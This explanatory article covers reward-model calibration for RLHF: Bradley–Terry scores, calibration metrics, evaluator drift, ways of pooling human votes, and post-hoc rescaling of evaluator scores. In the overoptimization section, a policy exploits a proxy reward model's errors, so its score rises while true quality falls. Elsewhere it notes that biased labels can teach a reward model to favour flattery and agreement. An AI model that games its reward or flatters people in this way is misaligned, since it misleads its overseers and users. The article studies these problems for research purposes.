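# Recalibrating learned reward models against their own history and aggregated human judgments

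## What a reward model's scores mean and how they go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that should be higher the more people would like the response. People cannot grade everything a language model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to a limited number of human judgments and then use its scores in place of further judgments. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses and a training algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Some developers use an LLM judge instead of a reward model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to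 score outputs or choose between them. Here, "evaluator" means either one when the difference does not matter.

Evaluators make mistakes, and the mistakes can grow as the policy changes. Developers try to correct them by recalibrating the evaluator, which means changing its scores or refitting it so that it matches a chosen reference again. The reference may be human labels, the evaluator's own earlier judgments, or another evaluator. Judging how well this works requires knowing what a score means, and a single score from a reward model trained in the usual way doesn't mean much.

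### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of comparisons in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces where raters use a five-step or eight-step scale to mark how much better it is, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less bad.

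To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The margin is the difference between the two scores. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a large positive margin gives one close to 100%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the log loss, which is the average of −log σ(m) over all pairs, where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's.

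Suppose the network gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.2. The margin is 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 69% that a rater chooses A. If the rater chooses A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, about 0.37; if the rater chooses B, it is −log 0.31, about 1.17. Training then changes the margin in proportion to the probability the model gave to the other outcome, so a choice of A raises it in proportion to 0.31 and a choice of B lowers it in proportion to 0.69. Over many raters, these changes cancel out when 69% of them choose A. When many people have judged the same pair, the log loss therefore moves the predicted probability towards the share who chose A. But most training pairs have only one label, and on those a large enough network can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin, however divided people would have been.

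### The constant that no comparison fixes

Adding a number c(x) to every score for prompt x doesn't change the margin between two responses, because (r(x, y₁) + c(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + c(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The probability and the loss also stay the same, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine c(x), however many there are. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of training on preferences without a separate reward model, proves this for rankings of any length. It also shows that the constant doesn't change the best policy under the usual RLHF objective. The constant is therefore harmless in training, but it can mislead people who read the scores, because it may differ from prompt to prompt.

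If a reward model's scores average 2 for poems and −3 for answers to tax questions, the policy's average score on an even mix of the two is −0.5. If the mix shifts to three poems for every tax question, the average rises to 0.75, although no response has improved. Similarly, if an old reward model and a separately trained new version give the same set of responses averages of 1.6 and 3.1, the difference may consist entirely of constants added to the scores.

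In practice, c(x) is not entirely free, because one network scores all prompts and treats similar prompts similarly. This helps, but only within limits. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, scores can be meaningfully compared only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. If raters compared poems only with poems and tax answers only with tax answers, the network's architecture and starting weights, rather than people's preferences, determine the level of one group's scores relative to the other's.

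*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models' scores compare across prompts. It used 948 real conversations in which the user's next message showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and measured how often a well-received response outscored a badly received one to a different prompt. Several conventional reward models, trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, did clearly worse than the paper's own model, which was trained on four absolute levels of user satisfaction. That model had some advantage, since its training labels came from the same source and pipeline as the test labels. Still, the direction of the result is what the algebra predicts, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt.

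Correcting for the constant takes little effort. To compare many reward models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. This is enough on a fixed set of prompts, because the per-prompt constants cancel when one policy's average is subtracted from another's. Developers who train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty have to do more. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero. Without this term, the models may give the same response very different scores even when they agree on every preference, and developers would mistake that difference for uncertainty.

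### A correct ranking with the wrong probabilities

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the pairs where the model gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer it in 70%. A reward model can be as accurate as another and much worse calibrated. For example, a model might assign exactly the right probabilities to three groups of 100 pairs, with each pair judged by one person. Doubling every margin, the difference between the two responses' scores, would leave its accuracy unchanged but make its probabilities too extreme.

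| First response preferred | Margin | Stated probability | Doubled margin | Stated probability after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.81 | 69% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 70% | 1.69 | 84% |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 90% | 4.39 | 99% |

Both versions score the first response higher in all 300 pairs and agree with the raters in 220 of them, an accuracy of 73%, so a leaderboard that counts correct choices would rank them equally. But in the last group, the doubled version predicts that raters will disagree with it about 1% of the time, and they actually disagree 10% of the time.

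A reliability diagram makes the fault visible. One sorts the pairs into bins by stated probability and plots, for each bin, the observed frequency against the stated one. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the doubled version's points lie below it, at 60 against 69, 70 against 84 and 90 against 99, which is the mark of overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

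ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of pairs in the bin and n the total. The gaps for the doubled version are 9.2, 14.5 and 8.8 percentage points; the bins are equally large, so the ECE is their plain average, 10.8 points. Before the doubling it was zero.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if people preferred the first response and 0 if they did not. In the example it rises only from 0.180 to 0.192, because most of a Brier score comes from real disagreement among people, which no forecast can remove. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that grade single steps of reasoning, notes that the Brier score usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration, while ECE can give a good score to a model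 that has stopped distinguishing between inputs.

The collapse that *Know What You Don't Know* warns of is easy to construct for preferences. The order of the responses in a pair is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* counts every pair twice, once in each order, before binning. If a reward model gives every response the same score, it always predicts a 50% chance that people prefer the first response. People do prefer the first response in exactly half of the doubled set, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score of 0.25 and the accuracy both show that the model doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones.

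Published calibration errors need careful reading because they can depend on how the models were selected or corrected before measurement. *RewardUQ* found ECE below 0.1 for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a standard test set of preference pairs, with the smaller models slightly overconfident when they were certain. Its procedure had already discarded settings that calibrated badly on validation data. Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for their own model and 8.81% for an older one, ArmoRM. They measured these errors on half of the test data, after fitting a two-parameter correction to the other half.

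Accurate reward models tend to be well calibrated too, but not always. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark RewardBench 2 and converted models' scores for four candidate responses into probabilities of being the best one. The correlation between accuracy and calibration was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic. It was weakest in mathematics and following precise instructions, perhaps because a small slip there ruins an answer completely. A benchmark of this kind has one designated right answer per prompt, so its calibration figures cannot show whether a stated 70% matches a 70–30 split among people.

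Whether miscalibration does harm depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them changes nothing. Reinforcement learning usually weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the scale matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which the trained policy's probability for a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(β·score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Doubling every score is the same as doubling β. An overconfident reward model therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though no one chose to weaken it.

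### Bias, drift and shift

Three different faults can lie behind a bad score, and they call for different repairs.

Bias may be present from the start. Lambert lists several known biases in human labels: raters tend to prefer longer answers, certain formatting, appealing openings, and responses that flatter or agree with them. A reward model that exactly reproduces its raters' preference for length is perfectly calibrated against those raters but still biased. Even a small share of skewed labels can bias a model. Peng and colleagues drew their labels from users' reactions in real conversations, and users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. A filter corrected about 572 labels that came from these complaints, or 0.3% of a dataset of roughly 186,000. Without the filter, their smaller model's accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%,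 while its accuracy on harmless prompts that called for an answer rose from 72% to 97%.

Evaluator drift is a change over time in how an evaluator scores the same items. A reward model with frozen weights, run the same way, does not drift. Its scoring can change when developers retrain it, and an LLM judge's scoring can change when developers edit the prompt or the provider replaces the underlying model. Developers can check for drift by periodically having the evaluator score an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels. Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its preferences, so only a change in the margins between scores, not a uniform rise, is evidence that a retrained model's preferences have drifted.

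Under distribution shift, the reward model stays the same but the items it scores change. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of reward models for tasks such as mathematics and coding, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from the training data, especially in models that output only a score. Detecting this requires human labels on the new items, because re-scoring old items returns the same scores as before. Since language models differ in how they write, and a reward model is most reliable on writing similar to its training data, Lambert advises collecting preference data from the current policy or a closely related model.

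### Overoptimization

Training the policy itself causes distribution shift, because it moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. This leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* reports that when this happens, the training reward usually climbs steadily while performance on downstream tasks peaks and then declines.

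Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these to train smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and watched the gold score. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed

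R(d) = d(α − βd),

with α and β depending on the proxy (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues had settled on this form with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, while below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

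Rescaling the scores can correct part of this problem. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy score would on average bring a fixed fraction of a point of gold. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, that fraction would be one half, and halving each proxy score's distance from the average would make the scores unbiased forecasts of the gold score. But under that assumption the gold score would never fall on average as the proxy score rose, and in the experiments it did. Some of the proxy's errors must therefore be of another kind. Only a change in the ranking can remove them, because a rescaling that preserves order doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. Gao and colleagues did rescale their proxies, under the heading "Recalibration", because all-or-nothing labels didn't record how confident the gold model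 was. They note that this made no difference to best-of-n.

The 2022 study left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimization adds no attainable gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M fitted the peak gain far better than linear growth in M, although log M fitted nearly as well in several settings. Their rule implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. Like the 2022 study, this one involved no people, so the exact form may not carry over to human raters. If it does, accumulating old comparisons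 will only slowly increase how far a policy can be safely optimized against a reward model.

### What an evaluator can be corrected against

Developers can check an evaluator against its own history, its other judgments, or pooled human judgment. Comparing its scores with past scores or those of earlier versions can show that it now scores the same items differently, but not which score was right. Checking its judgments for consistency with one another can show that some must be wrong, as when an LLM judge places A above B, B above C and C above A. Pooled human judgment is a consensus label or probability computed from several people's verdicts on the same item. Comparison with it can reveal bias and a loss of accuracy on new material, provided that the people do not share the bias. Human judgment is the most expensive of the three to collect, which is why the other two are appealing in arrangements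 such as self-rewarding training, where a model ranks its own outputs and learns from those rankings.

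## Turning many people's judgments into one reference

When several raters vote on the same pair of responses, developers need a rule that turns the votes into a target for training or checking a reward model. The rule matters because raters often disagree. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues used public datasets with several votes per pair. On average, 84% of raters chose the more popular response for summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 63% in MultiPref, another dataset comparing language models' outputs. Some of this disagreement is error and some is real difference of opinion, and developers can't tell which from the vote count alone.

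### Majority labels and vote shares

Suppose ten people compare two responses and seven prefer the first. A majority label records only that the first response won, as it would if all ten had preferred it. Training on this label, as on a single vote, keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards, which pushes the reward model towards certainty even though three of the ten people disagreed. A soft label records the vote share, 0.7, so training on it moves the model's predicted probability that the first response is preferred towards 70%.

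Training on each of the ten votes as a separate example has the same effect as training on the soft label, so developers need the original votes but no new method. According to Halpern and colleagues, typical preference datasets keep only the majority decision. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), a position paper, argues that this discards the correct target. A classifier outputs a probability distribution, and when raters differ systematically, the distribution of their votes estimates the target distribution better than any single vote does.

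But a vote share is only an estimate, and a poor one when few people vote. If 70% of a population prefer the first response and four people judge the pair, the vote share has a standard error of 23 percentage points. The four votes tie 26% of the time and favour the less popular response 8% of the time. It takes about 84 votes to bring the standard error down to 5 points. This noise also affects testing, because even a model that correctly predicted 70% would have an average squared error of 0.0525 against the shares of four votes. Halpern and colleagues prove that, on average, such noise adds the same amount to every model's measured error, so comparisons between models remain fair.

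When each item has only a few votes, training on individual votes may work better than training on their average. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained classifiers on images that many people had labelled. They either drew one vote per image at random at the start of each pass through the data or cycled through the votes. Both methods did better than training on the vote share when each image had only a few votes, and matched it when all the votes were used. Drawing votes at random has the same expected objective as training on the vote share, so the advantage must come from the course of training and may not carry over to preference data.

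Keeping the votes also doesn't ensure that minority views change the outcome, though it can make a model less overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three hate-speech classifiers: one trained on majority labels, one trained on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each rater. Soft labels didn't significantly improve performance on posts that raters disputed. The classifier with separate outputs did worst on those posts, but when it made mistakes at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label classifier. All three classifiers matched the majority on about 70% of disputed posts.

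### Estimating who is reliable

Developers can also give some raters' votes more weight than others'. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on voting theory and AI, lists this among the standard ways to combine labels. But it is difficult to judge the raters without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem in medicine, estimating how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. The algorithm calculates how often each rater departs from a set of provisional labels, then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

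Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Ana and Ben outvote Cleo on 25, Ana and Cleo outvote Ben on 10, and Ben and Cleo outvote Ana on 5. To keep the arithmetic short, give each rater one error rate and assume that either response is equally likely to be the better one. (The full algorithm estimates both the frequency of each true label and a separate error rate for each.)

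The first round uses the majority vote on each pair as its provisional label. Measured against these labels, Ana is wrong on 5% of pairs, Ben on 10% and Cleo on 25%, so the odds that a vote is right are 19 to 1 for Ana, 9 to 1 for Ben and 3 to 1 for Cleo. If the raters make mistakes independently, the odds that the majority is right are the product of the odds for the raters who agree, divided by the odds for any rater who dissents. These come to 57 to 1 (19 × 9 / 3) when Ana and Ben outvote Cleo, but only about 1.4 to 1 (9 × 3 / 19) when Ben and Cleo outvote Ana.

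| Votes | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, after one round | After the estimates settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Ana and Ben against Cleo | 25 | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Ana and Cleo against Ben | 10 | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| Ben and Cleo against Ana | 5 | 58.7% | 20.7% |

The second round uses these probabilities in place of the majority labels and gives error rates of 4.8%, 11.2% and 28.1%. In the third round, the probabilities for the five pairs in the last row shift to favor Ana's judgment. The error rates eventually settle at about 2%, 14% and 29%. If the raters make mistakes independently, this improves on majority vote, since one good rater can now outvote two weaker ones.

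The same votes could have another explanation. Suppose Ana and Ben outvoted Cleo on 25 pairs because they both favour longer responses, and that Cleo was right about all 25, while the majority was right about the other 75. Cleo then made no mistakes, but Dawid–Skene gives her the highest error rate of the three, and further rounds raise the probability it assigns to the 25 wrong labels from 98.3% to 99.3%. It also sides with Ana on the five pairs where Ben and Cleo correctly outvoted her, so it gets 30 labels wrong, compared with 25 for majority vote. Because the votes are the same under both explanations, no further calculation on them can show which is true.

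An aggregation method that assumes raters make mistakes independently can pick the wrong label even when it is given each rater's true error rate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models as raters, two of which share mistakes. The method picks the wrong label because it counts the agreement of the two similar models as two separate pieces of evidence.

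*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on only one of the four datasets. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority vote. Taking a single judge from each model family didn't restore independence. LLM judges may be an extreme case, since they share training data and methods, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. But human raters also share instructions and working conditions, and may share a preference for long answers.

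*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies weights of this kind to language-model training. It estimates raters' reliability and the underlying consensus together, and uses both to decide how strongly each preference pair should influence the policy. In all such methods, "reliable" means in agreement with other raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests basing weights partly on whether raters are consistent with themselves and whether their answers change with how a question is framed. Under such weights, raters who consistently dissent would keep more influence, as would raters with a consistent bias.

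### Correcting each rater's scale

Raters who agree about quality may still use a rating scale differently. One gives 80 out of 100 to any competent answer, while another rarely goes above 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without retraining the reward model. For each rater j, the method fits a straight line,

rating = α_j · r + β_j,

where r is the reward model's score, the slope α_j is how strongly the rater's ratings respond to it, and the offset β_j is the rater's general level. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls it towards the line of the average rater. The corrected offset is

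ω · (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (the population mean), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

τ² is the variance of the true offsets across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated offset. PEBS adjusts the slope in the same way. Suppose that the true offsets have a variance of 100, and that an offset estimated from a single rating has a sampling variance of 500. After five ratings, V is 100 and ω is 0.5, so PEBS treats a rater who seems 20 points more generous than average as 10 points more generous. After fifty ratings, V is 10 and ω is 0.91, so PEBS treats a rater with the same 20-point estimate as 18 points more generous.

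Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers from 0 to 100. With one shared line for all 1,394 raters, predictions of held-out ratings had a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Separate lines reduced this to 23.73, and pulling those lines towards the mean reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the shared line's error. The gain was still 7.55% when the method predicted later ratings from earlier ones.

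Most of the gain comes from learning which raters are generous or harsh. Correcting only the offset gives a 7.46% gain, and Raj finds that this part appears even with shuffled reward scores, which carry no information about the answers. Offsets don't matter for a reward model trained on comparisons, because they cancel when the same rater judges both responses. A positive slope changes the stated probabilities but not the ranking, so the share of correctly ranked pairs was 68.34% with and without the personal corrections.

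The pull towards the mean makes predictions worse for 28.1% of the raters in PRISM. It is strongest for raters with few ratings, so if those raters come mostly from under-represented groups, the method will erase more of what is distinctive about their judgments. With only three ratings per person, it did worse than the shared line, and Raj recommends waiting for at least five. Demographic data can't make up for having few ratings, because only one of six characteristics, gender, predicted a rater's offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. When Raj trained reward models to score coherence, the correction more than doubled the prediction error on two of four base models.

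### Raters to trust, ignore or invert

A rater's slope could also be negative, which would mean that the rater tends to prefer whatever the reward model scores low. After correction, Raj found only one such rater in PRISM, and the slope was barely below zero. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, designed a method for groups in which such raters are more common. It learns a reward function r together with a trust value α_k for each rater, on the assumption that

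P(rater k prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(α_k · (r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

Votes from raters with positive trust count as cast. Raters with trust near zero have almost no influence, and negative trust reverses a rater's votes. This makes even a consistently wrong rater useful, unlike one who votes at random.

The evidence comes from simulated raters and robots, not from people judging language models. The method succeeded about 85% of the time on a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole and one of four raters systematically favours the worse attempt. Training on the true reward succeeded every time, and giving all raters equal weight almost never did. Dawid–Skene can also represent a rater who systematically favours the worse attempt, by assigning that rater an error rate above one half, but a version of it learned more slowly on a simulated walking task and ended with a lower score.

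Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes fit a reward function and its opposite equally well, however many votes are collected. Hosseini and colleagues start training with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, which makes the first steps follow the majority. This led to the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, but never with one reliable rater and three adversaries.

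Few people who rate chatbots are adversaries, but someone with minority values can look like one. If a person disagrees with the majority on most of the pairs they judge, the method tends to give them negative trust and count their votes for the response they rejected. It also has only one trust value per person, so it can't represent someone who agrees with the majority about cooking but disagrees about religion.

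### What a consensus measures when people disagree for good reasons

Error rates and trust values assume that each question has one right answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is often false in a society with several cultures. If a user asks when Malaysia became independent, both 1957 and 1963 are good answers. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963.

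In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and could mark any number of them as acceptable. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three. A rule that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the other acceptable ones.

The 79% figure shows that participants found most answers acceptable, but not that they agreed on which ones. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that different answers appealed on different, coherent grounds, though Chua and colleagues offer these only as illustrations.

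They also didn't train a reward model, which can give two good answers equally high scores. Information about how good the answers are is lost earlier, when raters have to choose between them. An even vote calls for a margin of zero whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

A group can have preferences that no set of scores reproduces, even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Two thirds of the group then prefer X to Y, two thirds Y to Z, and two thirds Z to X. In the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of two thirds requires a score difference of log 2, about 0.69, so the three differences would have to add up to about 2.08. But their sum, (r(X) − r(Y)) + (r(Y) − r(Z)) + (r(Z) − r(X)), is always zero. A single reward model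 can do no better than score all three equally and predict 50% for every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use such a cycle to study how finely a reward model should distinguish responses. A reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes the score from that list. They divide the avoidable loss into two parts. The first arises when different responses have the same representation, and a more detailed representation reduces it. The second arises from cycles, and more detail tends to increase it by exposing comparisons that no single score can satisfy. If the representation doesn't separate X from Z, all the loss in the example belongs to the first part. Separating all three responses moves that loss to the second part but leaves the total unchanged, at about 0.057 per comparison.

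As the representation became more detailed, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, both on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes and kinds of sushi. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This doesn't mean cruder reward models are better in general, because a more detailed representation can reproduce any scores that a cruder one allows. With ideal fitting, its total loss can't be higher, so a rise must come from limits on the data or the fit. However, adding detail can't remove the loss due to cycles.

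Several reward models together can represent a cycle of majority preferences, which a single model can't. If each of the three people has a reward model with their own ranking, and the models are weighted equally, then two thirds of the models rank X above Y, two thirds rank Y above Z, and two thirds rank Z above X. Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated when, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that rank one above the other equals the share of people who prefer it.

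The method is practical because it doesn't need one reward model per person. A set whose size grows in proportion to 1/ε can provably keep the average squared difference between the two shares below ε, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the method builds an approximate set by adding models one at a time. The first reward model learns from the vote shares. Each later model learns from the remaining gaps between the vote shares and the current set's predictions, and the procedure then adjusts all the weights.

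They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human votes. Sets of two to four reward models had lower error on new prompts than the theoretical minimum for a single model, and the gains leveled off at about six models. But that minimum counts a single model's output as an all-or-nothing vote for the response it scores higher. When 63% of people prefer a response, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.137, while a Bradley–Terry model with the right difference between its scores predicts 63% and has no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a set predicts vote shares better than one calibrated reward model.

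A single reward model always favours the same response to a prompt, however narrow the vote. With a set of reward models, developers can train a policy on each one and then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. The members of the set don't correspond to real groups of people, though. If two questions each split a population in half, the vote shares are the same whether the same people side together on both questions or the two splits are unrelated.

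### The case for a single pooled reward

A single reward model is still the better choice for many purposes. When an answer is either right or wrong, a split vote mostly reflects mistakes, and a policy that matched the split would repeat them. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a standard in matters such as safety, and on highly contested questions they often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal to a policy that mirrors the population.

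A pooled reward also matches majority judgments better than the cycle example might suggest. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) for the common case in which each comparison has one rater. In that case, RLHF agrees with the majority on each pair when the majorities are consistent, and a response that would win a majority vote against every other ranks first. Dong and colleagues also cite an opposing result: with unrestricted preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. People who judge by similar criteria should produce fewer cycles than this result implies.

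Each added reward model requires another training run and usually another policy. Personal corrections require several ratings from each person, whereas a pooled model can learn from people who vote only once. Public chatbot arenas pool visitors' votes in this way to give each model one rating. If developers train the pooled model on vote shares, its margins still reflect how divided people were. Separate reward models are worth training mainly where a policy should give different answers to different people.

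### A shift that pooling leaves in place

Pooling averages out mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but not a tendency that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could create such a tendency. Raters under prolonged psychological strain, for instance from reading about abuse and self-harm, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that ask questions or suggest practical help. This preference would come from the work itself, not from a change in what the public wants.

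Suppose a fraction f of judgments are made under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. If that probability would otherwise be p₀, the pooled probability is p₀ + fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and adding raters from the same workforce doesn't remove the shift. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the alternative. If RLHF reaches its optimum, the policy's odds in favour of that answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

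The shift persists even if raters work independently. If they also judge alike because they share an employer, a schedule and the same material, their votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate an effective sample of about 48. Testing the reward model on held-out votes from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift, because those votes contain it too. If most raters are strained, Dawid–Skene would treat the others as unreliable.

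These numbers are all illustrative. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but little about people who compare chatbots' answers. Nobody has measured how many of these raters work under such strain, whether it changes their choices, or how strongly their judgments correlate. Nor has anyone measured the size of any effect on a real reward model, or whether it would survive later stages of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study on public models, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style work, not what causes that style. Finding the cause would require developers' records of what each rater had seen and when, or experiments that compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

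## Fitting individual scores to human labels

Developers can use human labels, whether single votes or consensus labels, to correct an evaluator without retraining it. They collect a calibration set of items that have both human labels and evaluator scores, and fit a function that predicts the labels from the scores. They then apply the function to every later score. Because this method needs only scores from the evaluator, it works for an LLM judge behind a commercial interface as well as for a reward model.

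### Three kinds of curve

Suppose an LLM judge outputs the probability that the first of two responses is better. The log odds of that probability can serve as the judge's margin, which is zero at 50% and positive when the judge favours the first response. The table covers 500 pairs, 100 at each of five margins, with one human vote per pair. The last three columns show the predictions of three standard methods fitted to these votes.

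| Margin | Judge's probability | People preferred the first | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 22% | 26% | 18% | 21% |
| −1 | 27% | 20% | 37% | 27% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 63% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% | 74% | 65% | 66% |

This judge is overconfident and favours whichever response comes first. When it rates the two responses equally, people choose the first only 40% of the time.

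Temperature scaling divides every margin m by the same number T and predicts σ(m/T). Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the calibration set, in this case T = 1.94. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence, but a margin of 0 gives 50% at any T. Temperature scaling therefore can't remove the bias towards the first response, and it makes the prediction at a margin of −1 worse.

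Platt scaling predicts σ(a·m + b). *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as a logistic regression with the model's own output as the input. The slope a corresponds to 1/T, and the offset b shifts every prediction in the same direction. With a = 0.54 and b = −0.46, all five predictions come within 7 points of the observed frequencies.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the margin rises. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm starts with the observed frequencies in order of margin. Wherever one is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall. Here it merges 22% and 20% into 21%. The result fits the table best, but each observed frequency has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so it is fitting some of the noise. With only a few labels at each margin,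 isotonic regression would fit the noise much more closely.

Temperature scaling never changes which response the evaluator predicts will win, but Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset. At a margin of 0.5, the judge above gives the first response a 62% chance of winning. Platt scaling lowers this to 45%, so the second response becomes the predicted winner. A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the margin. Its offset should therefore be zero, which reduces Platt scaling to temperature scaling. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, but it creates ties, as it does here between margins of −2 and −1.

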